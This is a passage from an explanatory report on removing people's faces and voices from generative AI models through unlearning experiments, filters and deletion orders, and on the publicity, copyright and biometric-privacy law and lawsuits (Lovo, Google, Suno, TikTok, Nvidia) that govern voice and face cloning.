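and the same must hold with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

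This is very hard to check on a real system, because estimating the distribution of retrained models means retraining many times, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. Researchers therefore use weaker measures. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) lists several, including accuracy on the forgotten and retained data, the quality of generated images, and whether a membership test can still detect the forgotten examples. A model can pass all of these and still differ from a retrained one in ways they don't measure.

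The definition also requires less than most people would expect. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forgotten data. If a model retrained without that data would still get an example right, the unlearned model should too. By this standard, Kim and colleagues' retrained VoiceBox had forgotten its ten speakers perfectly, yet it could still clone all of them. To stop imitation, researchers have to damage an ability that the model would have had even without training on those speakers.

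### Removing a face

Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, tried to remove 50 people's faces from Arc2Face, one at a time, starting from the original model each time. For each person they chose an anchor, a different face that was neither very similar nor completely unlike. They then fine-tuned about 4% of the model's parameters so that the removed person's embedding would produce a face like the anchor's.

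At each step, the network estimates the noise in a picture. If $\epsilon_f$ is the original model's estimate for the person to forget and $\epsilon_a$ its estimate for the anchor, the new target is

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_a-\eta(\epsilon_f-\epsilon_a).$$

With $\eta=0$, the model learns to imitate the anchor. A positive $\eta$ pushes the output further from the original face. This push was necessary, because in a smaller test with $\eta=0$ the similarity to the removed person fell only from 0.76 to 0.56. A second part of the training keeps the output for everyone else close to what it was before. Without that part, similarity for other people dropped to 0.23, which means the model had largely lost the ability to depict anyone faithfully.

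Over the 50 removals, similarity to the removed person fell on average from 0.78 to 0.31, while similarity for other people fell from 0.75 to 0.72. Image quality barely changed. An earlier method suppressed the removed faces almost as well but reduced similarity for other people to 0.44.

This is a good result for a single request, but each removal used several photographs of the person, and the experiment does not show what would happen after a thousand requests to the same model. The main scores come from the same face-recognition network that Arc2Face uses for its input, so Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues also ran tests with a different one. They built the anchor from pictures of another person in the dataset, and a company that did the same would be protecting one person by generating faces that resemble someone else.

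To break the link between a name and a face, *TEA* (2026) edits the part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that interprets the prompt, aiming to erase one, five or ten celebrities. The usual score is the share of pictures in which software still recognizes the celebrity, so a picture with no face in it counts as a success. *TEA* therefore also reports how often the pictures contain a face, which was at least 96.8% of the time. These scores come from ordinary prompts and do not show whether someone with full access to the model could recover the celebrity's face.

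An edit that targets a name would not help the cousin, because the model does not link her name to her face. *IREU* (2026) addresses her situation more directly by changing only the encoder that processes the user's photograph in a portrait generator, so that the encoder no longer passes on a particular person's features.

### Removing a voice

VoiceBox speaks in a random voice when it gets a text without a voice sample. For their own removal method, Kim and colleagues used such speech as the training target whenever the input was a sample from one of the ten removed speakers. The model learned to ignore those samples but still imitated other speakers. Using random voices avoids making one particular person the substitute, as a fixed anchor does.

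Similarity for the ten speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169, about the level for two unrelated people, while for other speakers it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Human listeners' average rating of how much the clones resembled the removed speakers also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28. The method also worked for a speaker who had never been in the training set. Similarity alone is not enough as a measure, however. Another technique in the same study lowered the score to 0.179, but the model had learned to produce noise, and speech-recognition software got 47% of the words wrong.

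*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied Kim and colleagues' code to a different speech model, F5-TTS, with less success. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity for the removed speakers fell only to 0.510, and imitation of everyone else became noticeably worse. The paper presents a competing method, but the size of the gap between the two results suggests that success on one model does not carry over easily to another.

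The number of people to be removed is a further problem. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) removed 1, 15 or 100 speakers from the StyleTTS2 model. They tried several ways of editing the model, and the table gives results for the one that best preserved its ability to imitate other speakers.

| Model | People removed | Similarity for removed people, before and after | Similarity for other people, before and after |
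|---|---|---|---|
| Arc2Face (faces) | 1 at a time | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| VoiceBox | 10 | 0.71 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| F5-TTS, same method as VoiceBox | 10 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.55 |
| StyleTTS2 | 1 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
| StyleTTS2 | 15 | 0.88 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| StyleTTS2 | 100 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.87 → 0.83 |

The scores are comparable only within a row because the experiments used different recognition software. On the StyleTTS2 scale, even unrelated voices score about 0.63. With 100 speakers removed, the model still imitated those speakers almost as well as it imitated everyone else.

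A stronger version of the method lowered the score for a single speaker to 0.48, but word errors in that speaker's clones rose from under 3% to nearly 8%. It also worked less well when it had to remove more speakers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues think the voices become too crowded, so that pushing the output away from one removed speaker moves it toward another. A popular voice service could easily receive more than 100 removal requests, and this experiment gives little reason to think the service could honor them by editing the model.

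### Filters on what goes in and comes out

A service can also control how people use a model without changing the model itself. It can refuse prompts that name certain people, compare each reference input with a list of people who have objected, or check the output before delivering it. A filter can cover a new person immediately, even one who was never in the training set, so it suits most people who might ask for protection better than retraining does.

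The difficulty is recognizing the right person. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that replaced any voice sample scoring above 0.86 for similarity to a blocked speaker. With only one speaker blocked, similarity for everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the score for unrelated voices. The filter had evidently misidentified most permitted speakers as the blocked one. A version given every speaker's true identity worked well, so the errors came from the voice matching and its default threshold.

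A better threshold would help, but Kato found that no single threshold solves the problem for Japanese voice actors, whose trained voices resemble one another. With a general-purpose English encoder, the software missed 32% of one system's clones of listed actors. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched about half the clones of unlisted people to an actor on the list. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors reduced these false matches to between 1.5% and 10%, which is still too high for automatic blocking.

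Lee, Shin and Lee's own method combines a filter with a temporary change inside the model, and it needs no retraining. The service keeps embeddings of people who have opted out. When somebody submits a sample from one of them, the software compares the model's internal activity with its average for 30 other speakers. The difference gives a direction that represents the person's voice. As the model generates the speech, the software takes the part of the activity along this direction, multiplies it by 1.2 and subtracts it. Similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488 for speakers who had never been in the training set. However, the scores for all other speakers are those of the unmodified model, on the assumption that the service never confuses them with someone on the list, which Kato's results make doubtful.

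Kim and colleagues point out that blocking one voice with such a list could deny the service to someone who naturally sounds similar. People who object must also give the company a voice sample or photograph so that it can recognize them, and those who object most strongly may be the least willing to do so.

Filters also work only where the company controls the model, because someone who has downloaded the model's parameters can run it without the filter. Even on a hosted service, checking the wording of a request may not be enough. *Bob's Confetti* reports that memorized material got through in sound and pictures, which such checks ignore.

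### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can sometimes require a company to destroy a model. The leading example for faces is the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The agency said the company turned face recognition on by default for most users while suggesting that it was off unless they chose it, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, which it offered to business customers.

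Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them. It also had to delete any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The last requirement mattered most, because a company that can keep the model loses little by deleting the photographs. In 2023 the FTC imposed a similar duty on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Clarifai says it deleted its OkCupid-trained models without being ordered to.

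Everalbum's models had a single purpose, and the disputed photographs were an important part of their training data. A general image generator has many uses, and the cousin's picture was one of some 220 million it learned from. Deleting the whole model would be a large loss for the developer and its customers, and it would undo a change that nobody could see. A court might well consider this disproportionate, even if she could prove that the developer had used her picture. If the developer had published the model's parameters, a deletion order would also leave the copies on other people's computers in place.

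This argument is weaker when a company has misused many people's data. The three million OkCupid photographs would make up more than 1% of a training set of that size. If regulators ordered deletion only when one person's share was large, they would favor companies that took a little from each of many people. Developers replace their models regularly, so regulators could order them to leave the disputed data out of the next version and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. That would be much cheaper than destroying the model immediately, and it would still remove the data's influence from the company's products.

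Such an order would not stop the next version from imitating the cousin from a photograph. To prevent that, a regulator would have to set conditions on the imitation feature itself, such as a live check like the one Alania-2 already uses before it fine-tunes a voice.

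## Rights over the use of a recognizable face or voice

Courts and legislatures have done more to protect people from recognizable imitations than from the use of their faces and voices in AI training. In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. The right varies by state, and most versions are older than generative AI. Judges developed them for cases such as an advertiser putting a film star's picture on a package.

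### What a claim requires

To win a claim in New York, a person must prove that the defendant used their name, picture or voice in the state, for advertising or trade, and without written consent, according to the federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) in *Opinion and Order*. The public must also be able to recognize the person. The claim can still fail if the use is protected free expression, such as news reporting or parody. The person doesn't have to be famous, though fame makes recognition easier to prove.

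Suppose an app company clones a best man's voice from a wedding video and sells it to party planners. If his friends recognize the voice, he has a fairly ordinary claim. If the company instead adds his toast to five million hours of training speech, he would struggle to prove almost every element of that claim, because no customer hears him and the company isn't using his identity to sell anything.

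The cousin's position is even weaker. California's publicity statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, covers a photograph only if the person in it is readily identifiable. It excludes people who appear only as part of a group, such as a street crowd, unless they are singled out. A guest on a packed dance floor might not qualify even if the studio's picture appeared in an advertisement.

One can argue that training is itself a commercial use, because a speech company needs recordings to build its product and so benefits from each speaker's voice, whether or not the product sounds like any of them. Some statutes are broad enough to allow this reading. California's, for example, forbids the knowing use of another person's voice "in any manner" in products. But these laws protect identity, so a court would have to find that a company had used someone's identity even though nothing it sold would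 remind anybody of that person, and the recent voice cases have not gone that far.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York who sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In 2020 an anonymous customer paid Lehrman $1,200 after assuring him that the recordings were for "research purposes only." A few months earlier, another had paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio ads. According to their complaint, both customers were from Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voice-overs.

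The actors later heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling that voice under the name Kyle Snow and a clone of Sage's voice under the name Sally Coleman. The company told the actors' lawyers that it had made both from the Fiverr recordings but that its use was "fully permissioned." The actors sued in May 2024. When Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the case, he had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true and decide which claims the law would allow.

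| Claim | Ruling in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York publicity law | Goes forward | A clone can be a use of the actor's own voice |
| Breach of contract | Goes forward | Lovo's messages promised limited uses |
| Trademark | Dismissed | The voices were mainly the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's recording to investors | Goes forward | Lovo used part of the actual recording |
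| Copyright, for training | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for the clones | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sounds |

Lovo's main defense to the publicity claim was that New York's 2021 law on digital replicas of deceased performers implied that living people had no such protection. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held, in a case about a video-game character, that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait," so legislators did not need to mention living people. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, notes that he treated a voice clone as a recognizable representation of someone's identity.

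The time limit was a more serious obstacle. People in New York have one year to bring a publicity claim, and the year normally starts when the defendant first publishes the material, even if the person depicted doesn't know about it. Lovo had been advertising the voices for more than a year. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices, which might count as fresh publication each time. That reasoning would be hard to apply to training. Companies train models in private, so if the year ran from the date of training, it could end before the speaker had any way of finding out.

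Copyright law came closer to addressing training, but only as a form of copying. Lehrman and Sage said that Lovo had used their recordings "to train Genny," its speech generator, but they didn't explain what this meant, so the judge couldn't tell which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo had allegedly infringed. He suggested that fixing the complaint might be "even straightforward," though Lovo could still argue that training was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a license. Two California judges had accepted that defense from other AI companies the month before (Crowell & Moring, *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*, 2025).

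The clones themselves did not infringe copyright, because federal law expressly lets people make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one. This rule protects cover bands and impressionists, and Oetken saw no reason to read it differently for software.

The contract claim may be the most useful for someone who objects to training. Lehrman had asked whether his recordings would be used for anything beyond the research project, and the customer replied that they would not. If that was a binding promise, training a commercial speech generator on them could break it even if no listener recognized him. Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers much wider rights, but Oetken found it plausible that the chat messages overrode them. Tushnet's blog post *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) calls the case a reminder of the hazards of careless contracts with people one does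 not employ. Most people in scraped datasets cannot bring this claim because they made no contract.

The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo challenged the revised training claim that September in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Oetken had not ruled on the motion when he paused the case in May 2026, after Lovo filed for bankruptcy and less than three weeks before a scheduled hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets at $245,224. Even if the actors eventually win, there may be little money to collect, especially if they share it with the thousands of other speakers they hoped to represent.

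### A familiar voice on NotebookLM

Google's NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. In *Complaint* (2026), David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, accuses Google of using his voice without permission. He says the default male voice has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. Google denies this and says the voice is based on a paid actor, according to the OECD's *NPR Host Sues Google Over Alleged AI Voice Likeness Theft* (2026).

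Greene sued in a California state court in January 2026, and Google moved the case to federal court. Google argued that Greene's real complaint was that it had copied his broadcasts. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, so this argument could have ended the case. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He held that the claims concerned the program's output, which allegedly sounded like Greene, and not the recordings that went into it. Copyright does not cover a voice, so he sent the case back to the state court.

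Breyer relied on a 1988 decision about the singer Bette Midler. Ford's advertising agency had licensed a song she had made famous and hired another singer to imitate her as closely as possible. Midler won because permission to use the song did not include permission to copy her voice. Google pointed out that a human had done the imitating in that case, but Breyer thought this made no difference.

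Breyer's order helps people who object to an imitation, but it may hurt those who object only to training. Greene's claims survived because copying was at most the means Google had used to produce the voice. In a footnote, Breyer added that copyright law would preempt Greene's unfair-competition claim to the extent that it was about the copying itself. If other judges agree, state-law claims about training alone could fail for the same reason. Copyright law could then block the cousin's claim without giving her another, since the copyright may belong to a broadcaster or a photographer. That outcome isn't settled, because Breyer decided only the first half of a two-part test, and the case before him was not about training alone.

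*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a state judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the complaint would fail even if every fact alleged in it were true. Greene, the former NPR host, can therefore continue his case, but he has not yet proved that the AI voice is his.

Google's training data could still matter as evidence. The Midler decision concerned a widely known voice that an advertiser deliberately imitated. If Google's engineers used Greene's programs to shape the voice, that would help him show intent. It might also help his claim under California's statute, because the Midler court held that the statute did not cover an imitation by someone else. The case looks very different if Google hired an actor who just happens to sound like Greene, since that actor has as much right to earn a living from his voice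 as Greene does.

### Artists' names in Suno prompts

Jason Isbell and several other musicians have brought a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, which makes software that generates songs from written requests. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the musicians accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes. They say that a user can type in an artist's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. They base their claims on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states.

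*Your voice is not a genre*, from the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker (2026), summarizes Suno's defense. Suno says that users write the prompts and that its software replaces artists' names with genre descriptions. It also says that its training data has no field for the artist's name and that nobody owns a musical style.

The last point is right about style, since Isbell can't stop other people from writing sad country songs, and musicians have always learned by imitating one another. But a recognizable singing voice is more personal than a style, as the Midler case shows. The point about names is factual, and the musicians can test it if the case reaches the stage where Suno must hand over evidence. If the software discards the name before generating anything, it is harder to say that Suno is trading on that name, though the song might still sound like the artist.

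On November 25, 2026, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint," a procedural step that some headlines made sound like a victory for the musicians. The day before, the musicians had replaced the complaint Suno wanted dismissed with an amended one that added 16 more acts, including The Chicks. Suno can make the same arguments against the new complaint.

The new complaint also covers Suno's v6 model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians say v6 still imitates artists whom users name. The v6 claim could be a good test of whether a publicity claim depends on the training data. A license from a recording's owner might settle the copyright question, but it would not necessarily include the singer's consent to a product that imitates her. Leaving her recordings out of the training data would not necessarily prevent an imitation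 either.

### Tsuda v. TikTok

The Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok to have videos removed that were narrated in an artificial voice similar to his own. Tsuda has a famously deep voice and is best known for playing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous account had used the artificial voice in more than 180 videos about urban legends and paranormal events. By November 2025 the account had over 200,000 subscribers, some of whom remarked on the resemblance.

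On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court became the first Japanese court to rule that the right of publicity can cover a voice. AsiaOne's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, as calling the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait." Using a voice without permission can infringe that right if the user obviously intends to exploit its commercial appeal.

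The court nevertheless dismissed Tsuda's demand, because the account had already closed and there was nothing left to remove. The Associated Press account suggests that the judges considered the use of Tsuda's own voice an infringement, but The Tokyo Ticker reports that they stated a general rule without deciding whether anyone had infringed his rights. The ruling concerned published videos, so the judges did not have to consider who had trained the voice generator or on what.

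No Japanese statute gives people rights in their voices. The Supreme Court recognized publicity rights in names and portraits in 2012, and government bodies have since tried to explain how existing law applies to voices. A Ministry of Justice study group treated voices as covered by publicity rights. According to a performers' union's guide to the group's draft report, labeling a clone "unofficial" does not make it lawful, and a character's name alone can point to a particular actor. The economy ministry illustrates how existing law applies with the example of an alarm clock sold with an AI version of somebody's voice. In October 2026, the ministry was considering whether to name voices explicitly in the law on unfair competition.

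These cases all began with a voice that listeners thought they recognized. People who object to training itself have relied on other legal grounds. Book narrators, for example, have sued Google and Meta over the development of voice technology, and their suits raise questions of biometric privacy (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, August 2026).

### What the new statutes cover

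Several legislatures have passed laws in response to voice cloning. Most of these laws extend older rights to convincing imitations, and they generally do not regulate AI training.

| Law | Status | What it restricts | Mentions training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Unauthorized use of a real or simulated voice, and tools made mainly for that purpose | No |
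| California's replica-contract law (AB 2602) | In force since January 2025 | Vague contract terms that let a company replace a performer with a replica | No |
| California's law on deceased performers (AB 1836) | In force since January 2025 | Replicas of dead performers in films, recordings and similar works | No |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | In force | Commercial use of a living person's name, picture or voice | No |
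| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | In force since 2021 | Certain commercial uses and replicas of people who have died | No |
| Denmark's copyright reform | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start in March 2026 | Publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone without consent | No |

Tennessee's law comes closest to regulating the technology itself. It defines a voice to include a simulation that people can readily attribute to a particular person, and it makes a company liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorization. This would probably cover a website offering a catalog of unauthorized celebrity clones, but probably not a general speech model that can imitate any sample, because most of that model's uses are legitimate. The developer's choice of training data doesn't determine liability in either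 case.

California's law on performers' contracts voids a term that allows a replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. This addresses a problem that a right of publicity can't solve, because most publicity laws count a signature on a broad release as consent. However, the law voids only the term about replicas, and it would seem not to cover a contract that allowed general training without any replica.

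For 70 years after a performer's death, California requires consent from whoever holds the performer's rights. The minimum award is $10,000. The law exempts news, satire, parody, documentaries and some other uses. New York's older law on deceased performers is narrower, and at first it allowed some replicas if the producer added a clear disclaimer.

Denmark's proposal is broader in that it covers everyone and does not require commercial use. A schoolteacher could object to a realistic fake video of herself even if nobody made money from it. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and social criticism. It would considerably help someone in the cousin's position if a stranger made a fake of her from the studio's photograph. But the right only covers making an imitation public, so it would not stop a developer from training on the photograph.

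Legislators have sensible reasons to concentrate on outputs. A court can listen to a voice clone and ask whether people recognize it, and the person harmed usually knows about it. Outsiders can't see training, and a right to veto it would apply to millions of people in a single dataset. But under likeness law in most of these places, a company can lawfully train on someone's voice, and the speaker can't object until there is a recognizable imitation.

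### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no general federal right in a person's likeness. Since 2023, senators from both parties have promoted the NO FAKES Act to create one, and singers, actors and record companies have campaigned for it. A Senate committee unanimously approved the latest bill, S. 4591, in June 2026, but an objection in the Senate stopped it from passing in November. The Senate can still vote on it in the ordinary way, but if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again.

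Under the version that senators introduced in April 2025, everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. This would be a property right that people could license but not sell during their lifetime. Each license could last up to ten years and would require a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses. A minor's license could last up to five years and would end when the child turned 18.

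These limits would have ruled out a contract like xAI's "perpetual" release for its tutors' faces and voices, at least as a license for replicas, but they would not have stopped an employer from pressuring a performer into signing a series of ten-year licenses. The law professor Jennifer Rothman, who has written about the bill's successive drafts, has warned that licensing can leave people with little control over their own replicas.

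The 2025 bill would have imposed liability mainly for publishing or distributing a replica without permission. It also covered products and services designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of particular people. A company would not have infringed the right merely because it trained a general speech model on thousands of voices or because its model could imitate someone.

Online platforms would have had to remove a replica promptly after a valid complaint. Larger services that host user uploads would also have had to search for other copies, using digital fingerprints of the file. Platforms that followed these rules would have been protected from damages. For others, fixed damages would have started at $5,000 for each work containing a replica, and at more for companies. People could instead have sought compensation for their actual losses.

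The exceptions covered news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. For instance, a documentary maker could use a replica of a historical figure as long as it didn't mislead viewers into thinking the footage was real.

### Performers, satirists and the problem of over-removal

The voice cases help explain why performers want a federal law. Lehrman and Sage had a year to sue, and the defendant went bankrupt before they got a trial. Tsuda had to take a large platform to court over an anonymous account that disappeared before the judges could order anything. A quick removal procedure would have helped him more than a ruling. For people who can't afford a lawsuit, including nearly everyone at the wedding, it would also be the only realistic remedy.

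Performers also have a growing market to protect. The actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have made deals that let the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs copy their voices. Few customers would pay for an authorized clone if they could lawfully use an unauthorized one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes the bill because it thinks the bill would suppress lawful speech. Platforms risk large damages if they leave a video up after a complaint but lose almost nothing by taking down a harmless parody, so the EFF expects them to remove anything doubtful. Fingerprinting would make this worse, in its view, because software can detect that two clips match but not that one is a parody of the other. The EFF has also objected to the bill's rules on software tools and to a procedure that would let people unmask anonymous users without first getting a judge's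 approval.

Exceptions for satire only partly solve this problem, because a court applies them long after the platform has removed the video, and political satire often loses its point within a week. The bill's penalties for false complaints would discourage some abuse, but they would apply only if the person complaining knew the claim was false. A politician who believed that a mocking clone was illegal would risk little by demanding its removal.

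Impressionists sound like other people on purpose, and Kato's tests on Japanese voice actors suggest that platforms would make many mistakes if they tried to find imitations by voice alone. Matching the fingerprints of specific files is much more reliable. Requiring platforms to remove only exact or near-exact copies of a clip that someone has already complained about would do less damage than requiring them to detect a person's voice wherever it appears.

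Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about procedure. Hardly anyone defends using a cloned voice to advertise products without the speaker's consent. The hard cases are videos whose legal status depends on context. The bill leaves the first decision about these to the platform, which has good reason to remove a video when in doubt. Requiring the platform to notify the uploader and restore the video unless the person complaining goes to court would give satirists more protection. It would also leave some harmful fakes online for longer, which is a serious problem when they are sexual. Congress has already addressed sexual fakes separately in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

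These objections are all weaker when applied to training. Requiring permission to train on someone's voice would not remove parodies from the internet, but it would make speech models more expensive to build and might leave small developers unable to compete. The NO FAKES debate has focused on replicas, so Congress has not had to weigh the interests of speakers against those of developers in training.

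### Britain without an image right

English law does not recognize a general right to control one's image. Celebrities instead rely on a claim called passing off, which requires a reputation, a misleading suggestion of endorsement, and damage. Rihanna won such a case in 2015 over a T-shirt with her photograph on it because buyers were likely to think she had approved the product. She would probably have lost if the shop had made clear that she had not.

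Passing off suits celebrities much better than ordinary people or little-known performers. Passengers who hear an artificial voice announce the next station don't think anybody is endorsing the railway. Gayanne Potter, the voiceover artist behind ScotRail's first artificial announcer, would therefore have struggled with a passing off claim even without her contract with ReadSpeaker.

The British government asked about digital replicas in a consultation on copyright and AI that it opened in December 2024, but whether to create a new right was still under debate in late 2026. Performers have pressed for stronger protection. In a ballot that the actors' union Equity held in December 2025, more than 99% of those who voted said that, to win better terms on AI, they would refuse to let producers scan them digitally. Like American critics, opponents of a new property right worry about its effects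 on parody and reporting. They also point out that people can sign property away, and that performers with little bargaining power would be the most likely to do so.

Potter's case supports that last concern. ReadSpeaker says that she agreed to its use of her voice, so a new right that yielded to a signed contract might not have helped her. Under a rule like California's, it would matter whether the contract had described train announcements, or anything like them, in reasonably specific terms. That rule might not have helped her either if she had a lawyer or union negotiating for her, but it would at least have directed attention to what she knew when she signed.

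## Biometric and data-protection law on collecting faces and voices

A publicity claim usually requires an output that somebody recognizes. Biometric and data-protection laws can apply earlier, when a company collects or measures a face or voice, even if nobody sees or hears the result. Illinois requires written permission before a company takes certain measurements of a person's body. European law covers any information about an identifiable person but accepts several justifications besides permission.

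### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 protects fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry, or face geometry. Individuals can sue under it, and a court can award them $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Seven Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators sued Nvidia, a chipmaker that also builds speech models, and their *Complaint* (2026) applies each of BIPA's duties to AI training.

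| BIPA section | What a company must do | What the complaint says Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | Publish a schedule for keeping and destroying the data | Published none that covers people who aren't its customers |
| 15(b) | Give written notice of the purpose and duration, and get a written release | Never told or asked the speakers |
| 15(c) | Not sell or otherwise profit from the data | Sold speech models built on it |
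| 15(d) | Not disclose the data without consent, with a few exceptions | Published some models' parameters for anyone to download |
| 15(e) | Protect the data with reasonable care | Failed to protect it from disclosure |

The notice has to be specific. Amazon told people who set up Voice ID on its Alexa speakers that the device would learn to recognize their voices. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed* explains that this may not have been enough, because Amazon did not say it was capturing a "voiceprint, a biometric identifier," though the judge called the question "a close call."

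Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) does not count a photograph as a biometric identifier, so a developer that only downloads a person's photograph has not collected one. If the developer's software then measures the face in the photograph, the developer may well have collected a biometric identifier. The Act has no exemption for pictures that are already public.

Location is a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs with facial measurements. Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining it, and a federal judge in Washington State let the suits go ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric training data privacy suit to go ahead*. But both companies won in 2022 because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois. A developer that trains its models in another state can make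 the same argument. The Nvidia plaintiffs reply that they recorded their voices in Illinois, that the recordings were labeled as the work of Chicago broadcasters, and that Nvidia sells the resulting products in the state.

### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

BIPA does not define "voiceprint." A speaker embedding seems a strong candidate, since samples of the same voice give similar numbers. Ordinary training is a harder case, because a model that learns to predict the next piece of sound may never compute anything that represents one particular speaker.

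Courts have mostly asked whether the data can identify someone. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer objected to software that took drive-through orders. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, by Kaamel, a company that sells compliance services, gives a useful account of the 2022 ruling. The judge wrote that pitch, volume or accent alone does not identify anyone, but let the case continue because the customer also alleged that the system combined its measurements to recognize returning customers. The case was later dismissed with prejudice, which bars the customer from filing it again (Mealey's, *Customer, McDonald's*).

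*Zellmer v. Meta* is discouraging for people who appear in photographs that others upload. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook computed a "face signature" from each face to suggest whom to tag. The trial judge ruled against him because he thought it practically impossible for Facebook to get consent from everyone without an account. The federal appeals court for the western states also ruled against Zellmer, but because the signature could not identify him and so was not covered by Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). A company is therefore in a better position under BIPA if it has no other information about a bystander, such as a name.

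Judges disagree about whether Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers data that cannot identify a person. One court let a woman who had only spoken to someone else's Alexa pursue her claim, although Amazon said it could not identify people like her. Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right* describes a growing split among the lower courts and argues that BIPA should cover only data that can identify a person.

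One technical claim in the Nvidia complaint is that the company computed voiceprints during training. Some evidence for this comes from a company blog post, which says that speaker-verification models helped rate the output of Magpie, Nvidia's speech generator. Such software normally computes an embedding of a real recording to judge whether a generated voice matches it. Nvidia therefore probably computed embeddings for some speakers, though the post does not show whose.

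The other claim is that the voiceprints remain in the finished model, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing." That claim is much weaker for general training. When Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox without ten speakers' recordings, it imitated those speakers almost as well as before, so a model's ability to reproduce a voice is poor evidence that it contains measurements of that voice. The plaintiffs could lose on this point and still win on collection, because BIPA requires the release before a company collects a voiceprint, whatever happens to it afterwards.

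### The nine suits of May 2026

Between May 11 and 13, 2026, the same group of plaintiffs filed nine proposed class actions in Chicago's federal court against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. In *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, Meisel (2026) calls the suits a new frontier for BIPA, which has mostly produced cases about fingerprint time clocks. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin and Phil Rogers, retired television journalists well known in Chicago, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks.

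The plaintiffs want damages and an order to destroy the voiceprints. In the Nvidia case, they also want the company to identify its sources and either destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed recordings.

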